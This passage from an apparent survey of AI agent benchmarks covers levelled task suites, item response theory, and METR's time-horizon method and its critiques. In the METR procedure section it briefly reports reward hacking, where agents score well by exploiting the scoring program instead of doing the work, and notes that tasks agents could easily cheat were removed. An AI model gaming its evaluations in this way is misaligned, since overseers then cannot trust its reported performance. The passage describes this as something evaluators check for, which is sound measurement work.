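Success rates fall from each level to the next for people and for most of the ten agents tested. Gemini and Claude did better at level 2 than at level 1, but level 1 has only 25 tasks, and one more success there would have reversed the order for either model. These exceptions may still reflect a real effect. General-purpose models of mid-2025 were poor at clicking the right spot and tended to use shortcuts such as typing a web address, which don't help at level 1 because the tasks prescribe the route.

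*AgentSynth* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) raises the difficulty level by making tasks longer. A language model proposed an easy desktop task, another agent carried it out, and the first model proposed a follow-up, until there were six subtasks. A model then wrote requests that each summarised the first one, two or more subtasks as a single task. A level 4 task is a chain of four subtasks, each of which an agent has already completed separately.

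From level 1 to level 6, the average number of steps rises from 5 to 45, and the average number of programs from 1.2 to 3.3. The number of steps over which the agent has to remember something grows from 2 to 18. GPT-5.1 completed 62, 32, 20, 22, 16 and 14 percent of the tasks at levels 1 to 6. Each level had 50 tasks, so the small rise at level 4 amounts to one task. People completed 70 percent of a sample of 20 level 6 tasks.

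Xie, Xu and colleagues also had a model write long tasks in one go and kept only those an agent could complete. GPT-5.1 solved 60 percent of the tasks meant to take 5 to 10 actions and still 48 percent of those meant to take 20 to 30. But the agent had completed only 11 percent of the proposed tasks in the longest group, so the filter probably removed the hard ones. Discarding every task that an agent can't finish may leave long tasks that are fairly easy.

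Each level of *MMBench-GUI* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is a different kind of test, from questions about screenshots at the first level to tasks that involve several programs at the last. The scores in the table are percentages, and those for level 1 are adjusted for the number of answer options. Agents had up to 50 steps at levels 3 and 4.

| Level | Test | Items | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | UI-TARS-72B-DPO |
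|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answer a multiple-choice question about a screenshot | 3,582 | 53–60 | 36–39 | 36–42 |
| 2 | Locate the button or field that a description refers to | 3,574 | 2.9 | 4.7 | 74.3 |
| 3 | Complete a task in one program | 719 | 9.4 | 8.0 | 25.3 |
| 4 | Complete a task across several programs | 248 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 8.0 |

All eight agents tested at the top two levels scored lower at level 4 than at level 3. The lower levels don't follow this pattern. GPT-4o scored lowest at level 2, while UI-TARS, a model trained for graphical interfaces, scored highest there. The skill tested at level 2 still matters at level 3. GPT-4o's level 3 score rose from 9.4 to 26.6 percent when Wang, Wu and colleagues added a small model that finds the right place to click.

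### What "level 3" means

| Benchmark | What rises with the level | What level 3 means | Does agents' success fall in order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Steps and tools that people needed | Any number of steps and tools | Yes, according to its designers |
| OS-MAP | Work the user leaves to the agent | Adapting to the unexpected | For most agents |
| AgentSynth | Number of chained subtasks | Three subtasks in a row | Yes, except for a one-task difference |
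| MMBench-GUI | Kind of test | A complete task in one program | Only from level 3 to level 4 |

The same task can have different levels in different benchmarks. MMBench-GUI uses OSWorld for its Linux tasks and puts tasks that use one program at level 3 and tasks that use several at level 4. OS-MAP reuses at least 255 OSWorld tasks. Its levels 1, 3 and 4 have only 182 tasks in total, so at least 73 OSWorld tasks must be at level 2. MMBench-GUI would put each of them at level 3 or 4.

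Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, tried to put tasks from many benchmarks on one scale. They divide an agent's trajectory into meaningful steps, so that a series of clicks in a font menu counts as the single step "adjust title fonts". A task's complexity $k$ is the number of such steps. An agent's autonomy is then the highest complexity at which its success rate $SR$ reaches a chosen threshold $H$:

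$$\text{Autonomy} = \max\{k \mid SR(k) \geq H\}$$

This count depends less on the interface than a count of clicks does, and unlike the time people take, it doesn't vary with their skill. But it leaves out two of Wood's three parts of complexity, dependencies between steps and changes in the environment, which are hard to judge from a task description. When the researchers had a language model compare tasks at neighbouring levels, it rated the higher-level one as more complex in 82.6 percent of cases.

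The formula can also give misleading results if the success rate doesn't fall steadily as the level rises. With a threshold of 21 percent, it would put GPT-5.1's autonomy on AgentSynth at level 4, even though the model fell short of the threshold at level 3. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues also require statistical confidence, which guards against such chance results but requires many tasks per level.

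### A hierarchy drawn from failures

Levels can also come from the ways agents fail. In late 2025, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, tested models as customer-support agents at a simulated retailer of computer parts. The best of them, GPT-5.2, completed 61 percent of 150 tasks. The researchers sorted the failures into five levels:

| Level | Ability | Example of a failure |
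|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool use | Nova 1 Pro entered "gold", a loyalty tier, as a customer's ID |
| 2 | Planning | Nova 1 Pro entered a product's name as its ID, without first looking up the ID |
| 3 | Adaptability | Gemini 2.5 Pro searched for "Vortex Labs", which the database spells "VortexLabs", and reported that the shop didn't carry the brand's cards |
| 4 | Groundedness (keeping to the facts at hand) | Kimi K2 Turbo searched for orders from 2024, although its instructions gave the date as September 2025 |
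| 5 | Common sense | A customer wrote that the name on her account "should be set to Sarah Kim", and GPT-5 tried to change it instead of looking her up |

Weaker models failed mostly at the first two levels and stronger ones mostly at the last two. This could mean that agents acquire the abilities in this order, but the pattern could also arise without any such order. An attempt that fails at the first tool call never reaches the point where common sense matters, so a weak model's failures wouldn't show whether it also lacks common sense.

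The boundaries between levels are also blurred. The first two failures in the table are nearly the same mistake, since both times the model put a value it had into a field that needed an ID. Kimi's wrong year was an incorrect tool-call argument, so it could count as a tool-use failure. Ritchie and colleagues leave a count of the failures at each level to future work. They describe the hierarchy as a diagnostic framework and say the abilities overlap and can develop in parallel.

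To show a real ordering, researchers would have to test each ability separately and find that models rarely have a higher one without the lower ones. MMBench-GUI comes close to such a test for work on a screen, and it found that the order depended on the model. GPT-4o could answer questions about a screenshot but not find a button on it, while UI-TARS was much better at finding buttons than at answering questions. The five levels are therefore better understood as categories of failure, though stronger models tend loosely to fail in the later ones.

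### Estimating difficulty from results

Item response theory requires no levels. Test designers have long used it for exams such as the SAT, a college admission test in the United States. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each test-taker one number for ability, $\theta$, and each task one number for difficulty, $\beta$. The chance of success depends only on the difference:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(\theta - \beta), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

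If an agent's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of completing the task is 50 percent. The chance is 88 percent if its ability is 2 points higher and 12 percent if it is 2 points lower.

Suppose that, over many attempts, agent A succeeds at a short bug fix 88 percent of the time and at a long one 50 percent of the time. Agent B attempts only the long fix and succeeds 12 percent of the time. A's ability must then equal the difficulty of the long fix and exceed that of the short fix by 2. B's ability is 2 below the difficulty of the long fix, so it equals the difficulty of the short one. The model therefore predicts that B would succeed at the short fix half of the time, although B has never attempted it.

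| | Short fix (β = −1) | Long fix (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A (θ = 1) | 88% | 50% |
| Agent B (θ = −1) | 50% (predicted) | 12% |

Only the differences between abilities and difficulties matter, so adding 5 to all of them would change nothing. Researchers often fix the scale by setting the average ability to zero. Most agents attempt a benchmark task only once or twice, so a program looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of all agents on all tasks.

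The Rasch model assumes that tasks have the same order of difficulty for every agent. This can't be true of MMBench-GUI's first two levels, where GPT-4o scored higher on the questions and UI-TARS scored higher on the button tasks. The assumption is more plausible for similar tasks, such as bug fixes.

### Separating the model from the scaffold

AgentSynth roughly doubled two weaker models' success rates on level 1 tasks by adding a scaffold that plans and checks its own work. Leaderboards often pair different models with different scaffolds, which makes the models' results hard to compare.

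Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, a paper from April 2026, address this by splitting ability into two parts:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(\theta_{\text{model}} + \theta_{\text{scaffold}} - \beta)$$

With any model, a scaffold rated one point higher would raise a 50 percent chance of success to 73 percent, and an 88 percent chance to 95 percent. The researchers could put four coding benchmarks on one scale because individual models and scaffolds appear on several leaderboards more often than exact combinations do. The average difficulty was −0.87 for SWE-bench Verified, 0.41 for SWE-bench Pro and 2.91 for GSO. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks ranged widely from easy to hard. These figures leave out tasks that no agent solved, because their difficulty can't be estimated from the data.

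Ge and colleagues tested the split on combinations of model and scaffold that were missing from the training data, though each model and scaffold had appeared there separately. They measured the predictions by AUC, the probability that a successful attempt had a higher predicted chance of success than a failed one. AUC was 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 0.852 and 0.839 for predictions based only on each task's average success rate. Adding the model's and scaffold's abilities therefore predicts success well for these agents.

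The ranking of individual scaffolds is less reliable. Of the 72 scaffolds, 46 appear only once in the data, so one successful pairing with a strong model may make a scaffold seem good. Anthropic's Claude Code ranks 65th. It appears only on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Claude Opus 4.5 did better with several other scaffolds. Ge and colleagues warn that adding model and scaffold abilities may stop working as companies train models together with their own scaffolds.

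The estimates can also make testing cheaper. An average run on SWE-bench Verified costs 350 to 500 dollars, but many of its tasks provide little information about a given agent. The information from a task is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's chance of solving it. This is 0.25 for a task the agent solves half the time and 0.09 for one it solves nine times out of ten. Ge and colleagues therefore chose each task based on the results so far, starting from a predicted ability for the agent. This prediction was about as accurate as an estimate based on ten randomly chosen tasks. After about 40 tasks, the method had no advantage over random selection.

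### Predicting difficulty before any attempt

New tasks have no results from which to estimate difficulty. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate each task on features such as how much specialised knowledge it needs and how easy a solution is to check. They then fitted a formula that predicts difficulty from these ratings and a numerical summary of the task's text. The table shows AUC for tasks not in the training data. For the last two rows, they trained the formula only on the other three benchmarks.

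| Tasks to predict | Average success rates only | With task features | Difficulty estimated from all results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |
| SWE-bench Pro as a new benchmark | 0.571 | 0.674 | 0.913 |
| GSO as a new benchmark | 0.637 | 0.719 | 0.912 |

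The features always improve the predictions, but the predictions are still much worse than those based on actual results. Some features also require more than the task description. On SWE-bench Verified, ratings based on the description alone reached 0.786, compared with 0.845 when the language model also had the tests, the reference solution and the repository. As in the study of 45,769 coding tasks, the best predictions need an existing solution. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the extra material made almost no difference.

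In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (August 2026), Krsteski and Meyer argue that AUC makes such predictions look better than they are. They collected results for 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, including function calling, web navigation and office work. When they gave every task the same difficulty, AUC was still 0.715. A randomly chosen success often comes from a stronger agent than a randomly chosen failure, so the agents' abilities alone are enough to rank many pairs correctly. The first column of the table above shows the same effect. Ge and colleagues' result holds up, but the evidence for it is the gain over that column.

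Krsteski and Meyer instead checked whether predictions ranked the tasks within a benchmark in the right order. They used rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for a random one. The correlation was 0.40 when the training data included other tasks from the same benchmarks and 0.23 for a new benchmark. In a similar test, the predictions were right about which of two tasks was harder 68 percent of the time for familiar benchmarks and 60 percent for new ones, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

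The most useful single type of information was entropy, which measures how uncertain a language model is about the next word. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out its reasoning about a task without attempting it. A small open model then read this text, and the researchers recorded the small model's uncertainty at each word. They estimate that the whole method uses about 4% of the text that agents would process in ten attempts per task. It could help a designer sort new tasks for an existing benchmark, but it is too inaccurate to replace test runs.

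### Broken tasks, strict graders and familiar answers

Item response theory estimates difficulty only from records of success and failure, so anything that makes agents fail counts as difficulty. If the grader for the short bug fix rejected half of all correct solutions because they used a different function name, agent A's success rate would fall from 88 to 44 percent and agent B's from 50 to 25 percent. The task's difficulty would then rise from −1 to 1.24 based on A's results, higher than that of the long fix, but only to 0.10 based on B's. An estimate using both agents' results would fall between these values, even though the bug is no harder to fix.

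The disagreement between the two agents may help researchers tell a hard task from one with a faulty grader. A strong agent eventually solves a hard but fair task almost every time, while a faulty grader caps every agent's success rate at the same level. Researchers can see this difference only if they have many attempts by strong agents.

If agents reproduce a fix from their training data, the task looks easy even when the bug is hard to find. Weak tests also make a task look easier by accepting incomplete work.

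Audits of the Berkeley benchmark, SWE-bench Verified and several computer-use benchmarks suggest that these errors are common enough to matter. Zhu and colleagues, cited by Ge and colleagues, found that such flaws can distort measurements of agents' performance by up to 100 percent. Errors that reject good work are likely to be concentrated among the tasks that look hardest. For example, more than half of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 often failed had serious problems.

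Lenient grading inflates success rates most where real success is rare. AgentSynth grades with a language model. In a test with deliberately altered results, this grader accepted 12 percent of near misses, such as a file saved under an almost correct name, and rejected 6 percent of good results. If it accepted 12 percent of all failures, GPT-5.1's true success rate at level 6 would be about 2 percent instead of the measured 14 percent. The actual error is probably smaller, because most failures are not near misses.

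Krsteski and Meyer suggest finding faulty tasks by comparing predicted with observed difficulty. A task that is much harder than predicted may be broken, and one that is much easier may be familiar to the models. They tried this on two Django tasks from OpenAI's audit, and both fit the pattern. The task with the unmentioned parameter `edit_only` was harder than predicted, and agents solved it in only 9 percent of attempts. The login fix, which some models could recite from memory, was easier than predicted, and agents solved it in 72 percent of attempts.

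However, two tasks with known problems are weak evidence, and because the method had predicted the same, roughly average difficulty for both, the comparison added nothing to the success rates themselves. Two faults can also partly cancel out, as in the first task, where strict tests make the task look harder while models that remember the parameter make it look easier. The task's estimated difficulty combines both effects, and the success rate alone can't separate them.

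## Human working time as a common scale: METR's time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human. It describes an agent by its time horizon, which is the human working time of tasks the agent is expected to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. This scale is more familiar than that of item response theory, which can rank tasks by difficulty but gives numbers with no everyday meaning. For example, the average GSO task came out 2.5 points harder than the average SWE-bench Pro task, but a reader can't tell from that how much work either one involves.

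METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains why it uses human working time as the scale. Agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the skills needed for single steps, and the time experts took on a task strongly predicted whether an agent would solve it.

### From timed professionals to a curve

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

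1. METR pays professionals to do each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. They have about five years of relevant experience on average. The human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the human time is two hours, and a fourth person who gives up after six hours doesn't count.
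2. The researchers try the model on a small separate set of tasks, choose a scaffold and fix failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability.
3. The agent attempts every task in the main set six times, within limits on time and on the amount of text it can process. Reviewers then check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work.
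4. A program fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of human time.

People who attempt the tasks don't always produce a usable completion time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR relied on an expert's estimate for 29 percent of the tasks in the January 2026 version of the suite.

The curve is the same logistic function $\sigma$ as in the Rasch model, with human time in place of a difficulty estimated from agents' results. If $t$ is the human time of a task, $h$ the agent's 50 percent horizon and $\beta$ the slope, then

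$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)$$

On the logarithmic scale, every doubling of working time covers the same distance, whether from one hour to two or from eight to sixteen. The steeper the slope, the faster the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer than its horizon.

### An agent with an eight-hour horizon

Suppose an agent has a 50 percent horizon of eight hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. A one-hour task is three doublings shorter than the horizon, so the agent's chance of success is $\sigma(0.6 \times 3) = \sigma(1.8)$, or 86 percent. A 32-hour task is two doublings longer, which gives $\sigma(-1.2)$, or 23 percent.

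| Human time | Doublings from the horizon | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 5 shorter | 95% |
| 1 hour | 3 shorter | 86% |
| 2 hours | 2 shorter | 77% |
| 4 hours | 1 shorter | 65% |
| 8 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 1 longer | 35% |
| 32 hours | 2 longer | 23% |

To find the 80 percent horizon, one looks for the human time at which the curve passes through 80 percent. The logistic function equals 0.8 when its argument is $\ln 4$, about 1.39, so the point lies 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.3 doublings below eight hours:

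$$h_{80} = 8 \times 2^{-\ln 4 / 0.6} \approx 1.6 \text{ hours}$$

An agent that completes half of all day-long tasks therefore has an 80 percent success rate only on tasks of about an hour and a half. Its 99 percent horizon would be just over two minutes. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons, because measuring them would require a large number of very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the result.

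The logistic curve is a convenient choice, but others are possible. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems, also tries a curve on which success decays exponentially with human time, so that each additional hour of work carries the same risk of failure. With the same eight-hour horizon, that curve would predict 92 percent success on one-hour tasks but only 6 percent on 32-hour tasks. On the Project Euler problems, the two curves gave almost identical model rankings and similar horizons. The choice of curve matters more for predictions far from the 50 percent point, such as the chance that an agent with an eight-hour horizon completes a task that takes a human a week.

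### Running time, coin tosses and a thousand short problems

An eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people eight hours, not to how long the agent works. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they look up less and often write code in one go. A long run also doesn't prove a long horizon. The week that Cursor's agents spent on their web browser, for example, was the agents' working time rather than human working time.

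The 50 percent is also an average over tasks, and few individual tasks have a success rate near it. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it first estimated at about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. Every run had the same result in 83 percent of agent-task pairs, compared with the roughly 60 percent expected if runs were independent and human time captured everything relevant about a task. When an agent repeatedly fails at a two-hour task, the cause therefore usually can't be inferred from the task's length.

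Adding more separate problems to a task doesn't make it longer on METR's scale. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up and finish in an hour. The same applies to searching ten million words for a few facts. METR wants coherent tasks that people can't easily split up. Its typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes another fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. This requirement excludes the easiest way to make a task look long, but it doesn't guarantee any particular planning depth.

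### Version 1.1 and its missing long tasks

The first suite, from March 2025, had 170 tasks. They came from RE-Bench, which covers research engineering in machine learning, from part of a larger collection called HCAST, and from a new set of very short software tasks. Leading models' time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks from HCAST. It removed 15 and revised 53, generally because a description was confusing, a scoring program was wrong or an agent could easily cheat. It also moved its tests to Inspect, software from the UK AI Security Institute. The table gives 50 percent horizons in minutes.

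| Model | First version | Version 1.1 | Confidence interval, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

The old models' horizons fell and the recent ones' rose, so the trend became steeper. For the same models, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days in the first version and 131 days in the new one. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so the measured speed of progress depends partly on which tasks are in the suite. Changing the test software had a smaller effect overall, but it noticeably changed the results for individual models. On the original tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes with the new software, and o3's fell from 94 to 78.

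Version 1.1 increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and used estimates for the rest. Such estimates can be far off, as METR found when it timed engineers on SWE-bench issues. The upper end of the scale, where all the leading models now are, therefore depends mostly on these estimates.

There were also too few long tasks to measure the best agents. METR can locate the 50 percent point only if the agent fails often enough on tasks longer than its horizon. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed, and METR could not establish an upper limit to its abilities.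 To assess Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on earlier trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR's own tests included an open-ended research project with a written report and a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget.

### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published a revised suite, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite contains tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original, as well as open-ended tasks that require judgment.

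The trend continued on longer tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the first study's doubling time of seven months. The new figures fit the older ones reasonably well. A 40-hour working week is 2.9 doublings above the 320-minute horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which was released about ten months before GPT-6 Astra. That makes one doubling every three and a half months, though the two horizons come from different task suites.

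Agents did worse on the tasks that require judgment. In one, a model has to design a new test of AI abilities, and METR's researchers grade the design. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, states that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. Both statements can be true only if a design can reach METR's bar without being useful, so the reported improvement is more credible than the exact level. Models also did worse than people at another task, scoring philosophical arguments.

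One likely reason is that companies train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This works well when a program can check the result within seconds, as it can for much of coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because the first sign of success may come months later and researchers may still disagree about it. METR had seen a related weakness in June, when Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to focus on in an open-ended research task.

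Still, the judgment tasks differ from the software tasks in subject and grading as well as feedback, so the lower results don't isolate the effect of missing feedback. The judgment tasks are also hard to place on a time horizon chart, because a curve needs many tasks with a clear pass or fail, and a panel of researchers can grade only a limited number of designs. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends for such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

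### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for agents by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this in October 2026 with METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 models, the latest of which was Claude Mythos in May. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible function $f$ of it, the same for all models:

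$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t)\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a model's ability. The function $f$ is fitted to the data and can take any shape that never falls, so a longer task can't count as easier. If METR's assumption were right, $f$ would be a straight line. It was close to a straight line over most of the range, but it was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take a person half an hour were only slightly harder for agents than tasks that take two minutes.

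Because of the flat stretch, the same growth in horizon can reflect different amounts of improvement. On METR's straight line with a slope of 0.6, any agent whose horizon grows tenfold raises its success on tasks at its old horizon from 50 to 88 percent. On the flat stretch, an agent's horizon can grow from 3 minutes to 30 while the agent gets only a little better at any task. Another tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to five hours, requires a much larger improvement.

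To check that the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted their curves to about four fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest. Both versions of their curve beat the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, such as GPT-4o. Some of these models' new horizons fell outside METR's original confidence intervals.

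The reanalysis barely changes the overall trend. The fit doesn't use release dates, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They also found, unexpectedly, that the abilities $\alpha$ from their own model, once rescaled, matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore measure general ability at software tasks well and human time less exactly.

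The flat stretch is far below the range that matters for agents with horizons of many hours, but $f$ isn't necessarily a straight line above it. The existing tasks go up to about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian note that $f$ could be unusually flat or steep beyond that. The latest doublings took less improvement than earlier ones if $f$ is flat between a day and a week, and more if it is steep.

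Human time also predicts success less well outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own work on questions about videos, which found little correlation between human time and success, and a study by Mertens and colleagues with a similar result for a wide range of economically useful tasks. The desktop tasks in OSWorld 2.0 that are easy for people but hard for agents also suggest this.

### Errors in the human times

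Even where human time is the right scale, METR has measured it imprecisely. The statistical method treats each human time as exact, although it may come from two or three people or from an expert's guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that different ways of handling this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. The horizons themselves changed much more. If the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals, by as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

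METR leaves out failed human attempts, and counting them raised time horizons by 28 to 47 percent. People who give up would mostly have needed longer than those who finish, so excluding them makes tasks look shorter than they are.

The doubling time is robust to an error that changes all human times by the same factor. If every human time is half of what it should be, every horizon is too, and the ratio between two models' horizons stays the same. The trend would be wrong only if the proportional error varied with task length. That could have happened if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals. The measured times for long tasks would then be too short relative to those for easy ones, and the true horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data.

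### OpenAI's own research tasks

Two days before METR's update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported success rates for work that its researchers had given to agents. In October 2026, agents completed an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 percent in March.

On METR's tasks, models reached that level more than a year earlier. GPT-5, released in August 2025, has a 50 percent horizon of 214 minutes in METR's version 1.1, within OpenAI's band of two to four hours. An agent with a 40-hour horizon and the slope from the example above would complete about 90 percent of METR's three-hour tasks.

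OpenAI's average also covers very different kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that its agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model. A single horizon for "research" would hide this difference of more than 50 points in success rate.

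METR's own caveats explain much of the gap between the two sets of figures. The first is that the professionals METR hires see each task for the first time, as the agents do, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Somebody who already knows the project would usually be faster. If OpenAI's times are those of its own researchers, a job it lists as three hours might take one of METR's contractors a day. In the eight-hour example, listing the same job as eight hours instead of three lowers the same agent's expected success rate from 70 to 50 percent.

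METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They are self-contained, their instructions are complete, and a program can check the result. Employees hand over work that depends on earlier conversations, and they judge the whole result. METR found in its first study that agents did worse on messier tasks, and in later work that their success dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic checks. For example, some SWE-bench patches passed their tests, but maintainers would not have merged them.

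Other evidence from real work is consistent with OpenAI's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two models in the title, which lead its index of general capabilities.

### Naam's objection

The writer Ramez Naam argues that such results show people have drawn the wrong conclusions from METR's chart. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares internal figures from OpenAI and Google with what the trend in 80 percent time horizons would predict. By his reconstruction, the trend put the leading model's horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. His central estimate for work inside OpenAI is about 12 minutes, 133 times shorter, and his estimate for Google is about 9 minutes, 177 times shorter.

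The 26.7-hour figure was converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rather than measured by METR, so errors in the conversion add to any error in the trend. It also describes the strongest model available, which may not have been the one the companies' staff were using. When Naam matched the models, which gives a fairer comparison, the ratios fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, but were still very large.

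The gap looks wider at an 80 percent success rate than it would at 50 percent. Some of the work that employees hand to an agent may be impossible, because a file is missing or the idea behind an experiment is wrong. Naam lists this among the criticisms he answers. If 15 percent of tasks are impossible whatever their length, an agent has to complete 94 percent of the possible ones to succeed at 80 percent of all tasks. For the agent with the eight-hour horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time would fall only from 8 hours to 5.3, but the length at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time would fall from 97 minutes to about 20. METR tries to remove impossible tasks from its suite, but a company's employees can't remove them from their work. Even on training-run checks, which suit them, OpenAI's agents fell just short of 80 percent.

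In this example, impossible tasks could explain a factor of five, but not a factor of 33. The rest would have to come from context, messiness and differences in the kind of work, or from a trend that overstates what agents can do.

Naam also argues that performance on real work is falling further behind, since OpenAI's internal 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts. The success rates for two-to-four-hour tasks are less discouraging. They rose from 23 to 46 percent in seven months. With a slope of 0.6, that rise corresponds to 1.7 doublings of the 50 percent horizon, or one every four months, which is close to METR's rate. With a slope of 1, it corresponds to one doubling every six or seven months. OpenAI's success rates for several bands of human time would determine the slope, and therefore whether performance on real work is improving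 at a similar pace from a lower starting point or improving more slowly.

His criticism applies most strongly to forecasts that treat the chart as a measure of all work, such as the scenario *AI 2027*. He finds its projected horizons more than 110 times too long for either company. METR makes a narrower claim. It has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A gap of 33 to 41 times between tidy software tasks and a company's daily research is within that range.

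## What separates easy from hard: length, planning depth, state and feedback

The table compares eight benchmarks by six features. A dagger marks figures that researchers counted or timed. The other human times are estimates by engineers or annotators, and the remaining entries are judgements based on example tasks. A dash marks a missing figure. The step counts for ProgramBench and OSWorld 2.0 are averages for Claude Opus 4.7.

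| Benchmark | Steps | Human time | Planning depth | Hidden state | Feedback | Interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley leaderboard, single requests | 1 | – | 1 | none | none | typed functions |
| τ-bench, shop | about 6 | – | about 6 | order records, the customer's wishes | tool errors, the customer's replies | typed functions |
| APIFlow-Bench, 20 subtasks | 14 calls† | – | several | expired tokens, outdated services | error messages | typed functions |
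| SWE-bench Verified | about 5 | under 1 hour for 91% | low | the relevant code, the grader's tests | the project's existing tests | command line |
| Terminal-Bench, fastText task | about 5 | – | about 3 | accuracy before training | a score after each training run | command line |
| ProgramBench | 93† | – | high | source code, untried behaviour | comparison with the original at any time | command line |
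| OSWorld | about 30† | 112 seconds† | low | little | the next screenshot | screen |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 318† | 1.6 hours | high | old records, messages that arrive mid-task | screenshots, but few signs that the result is right | screen |

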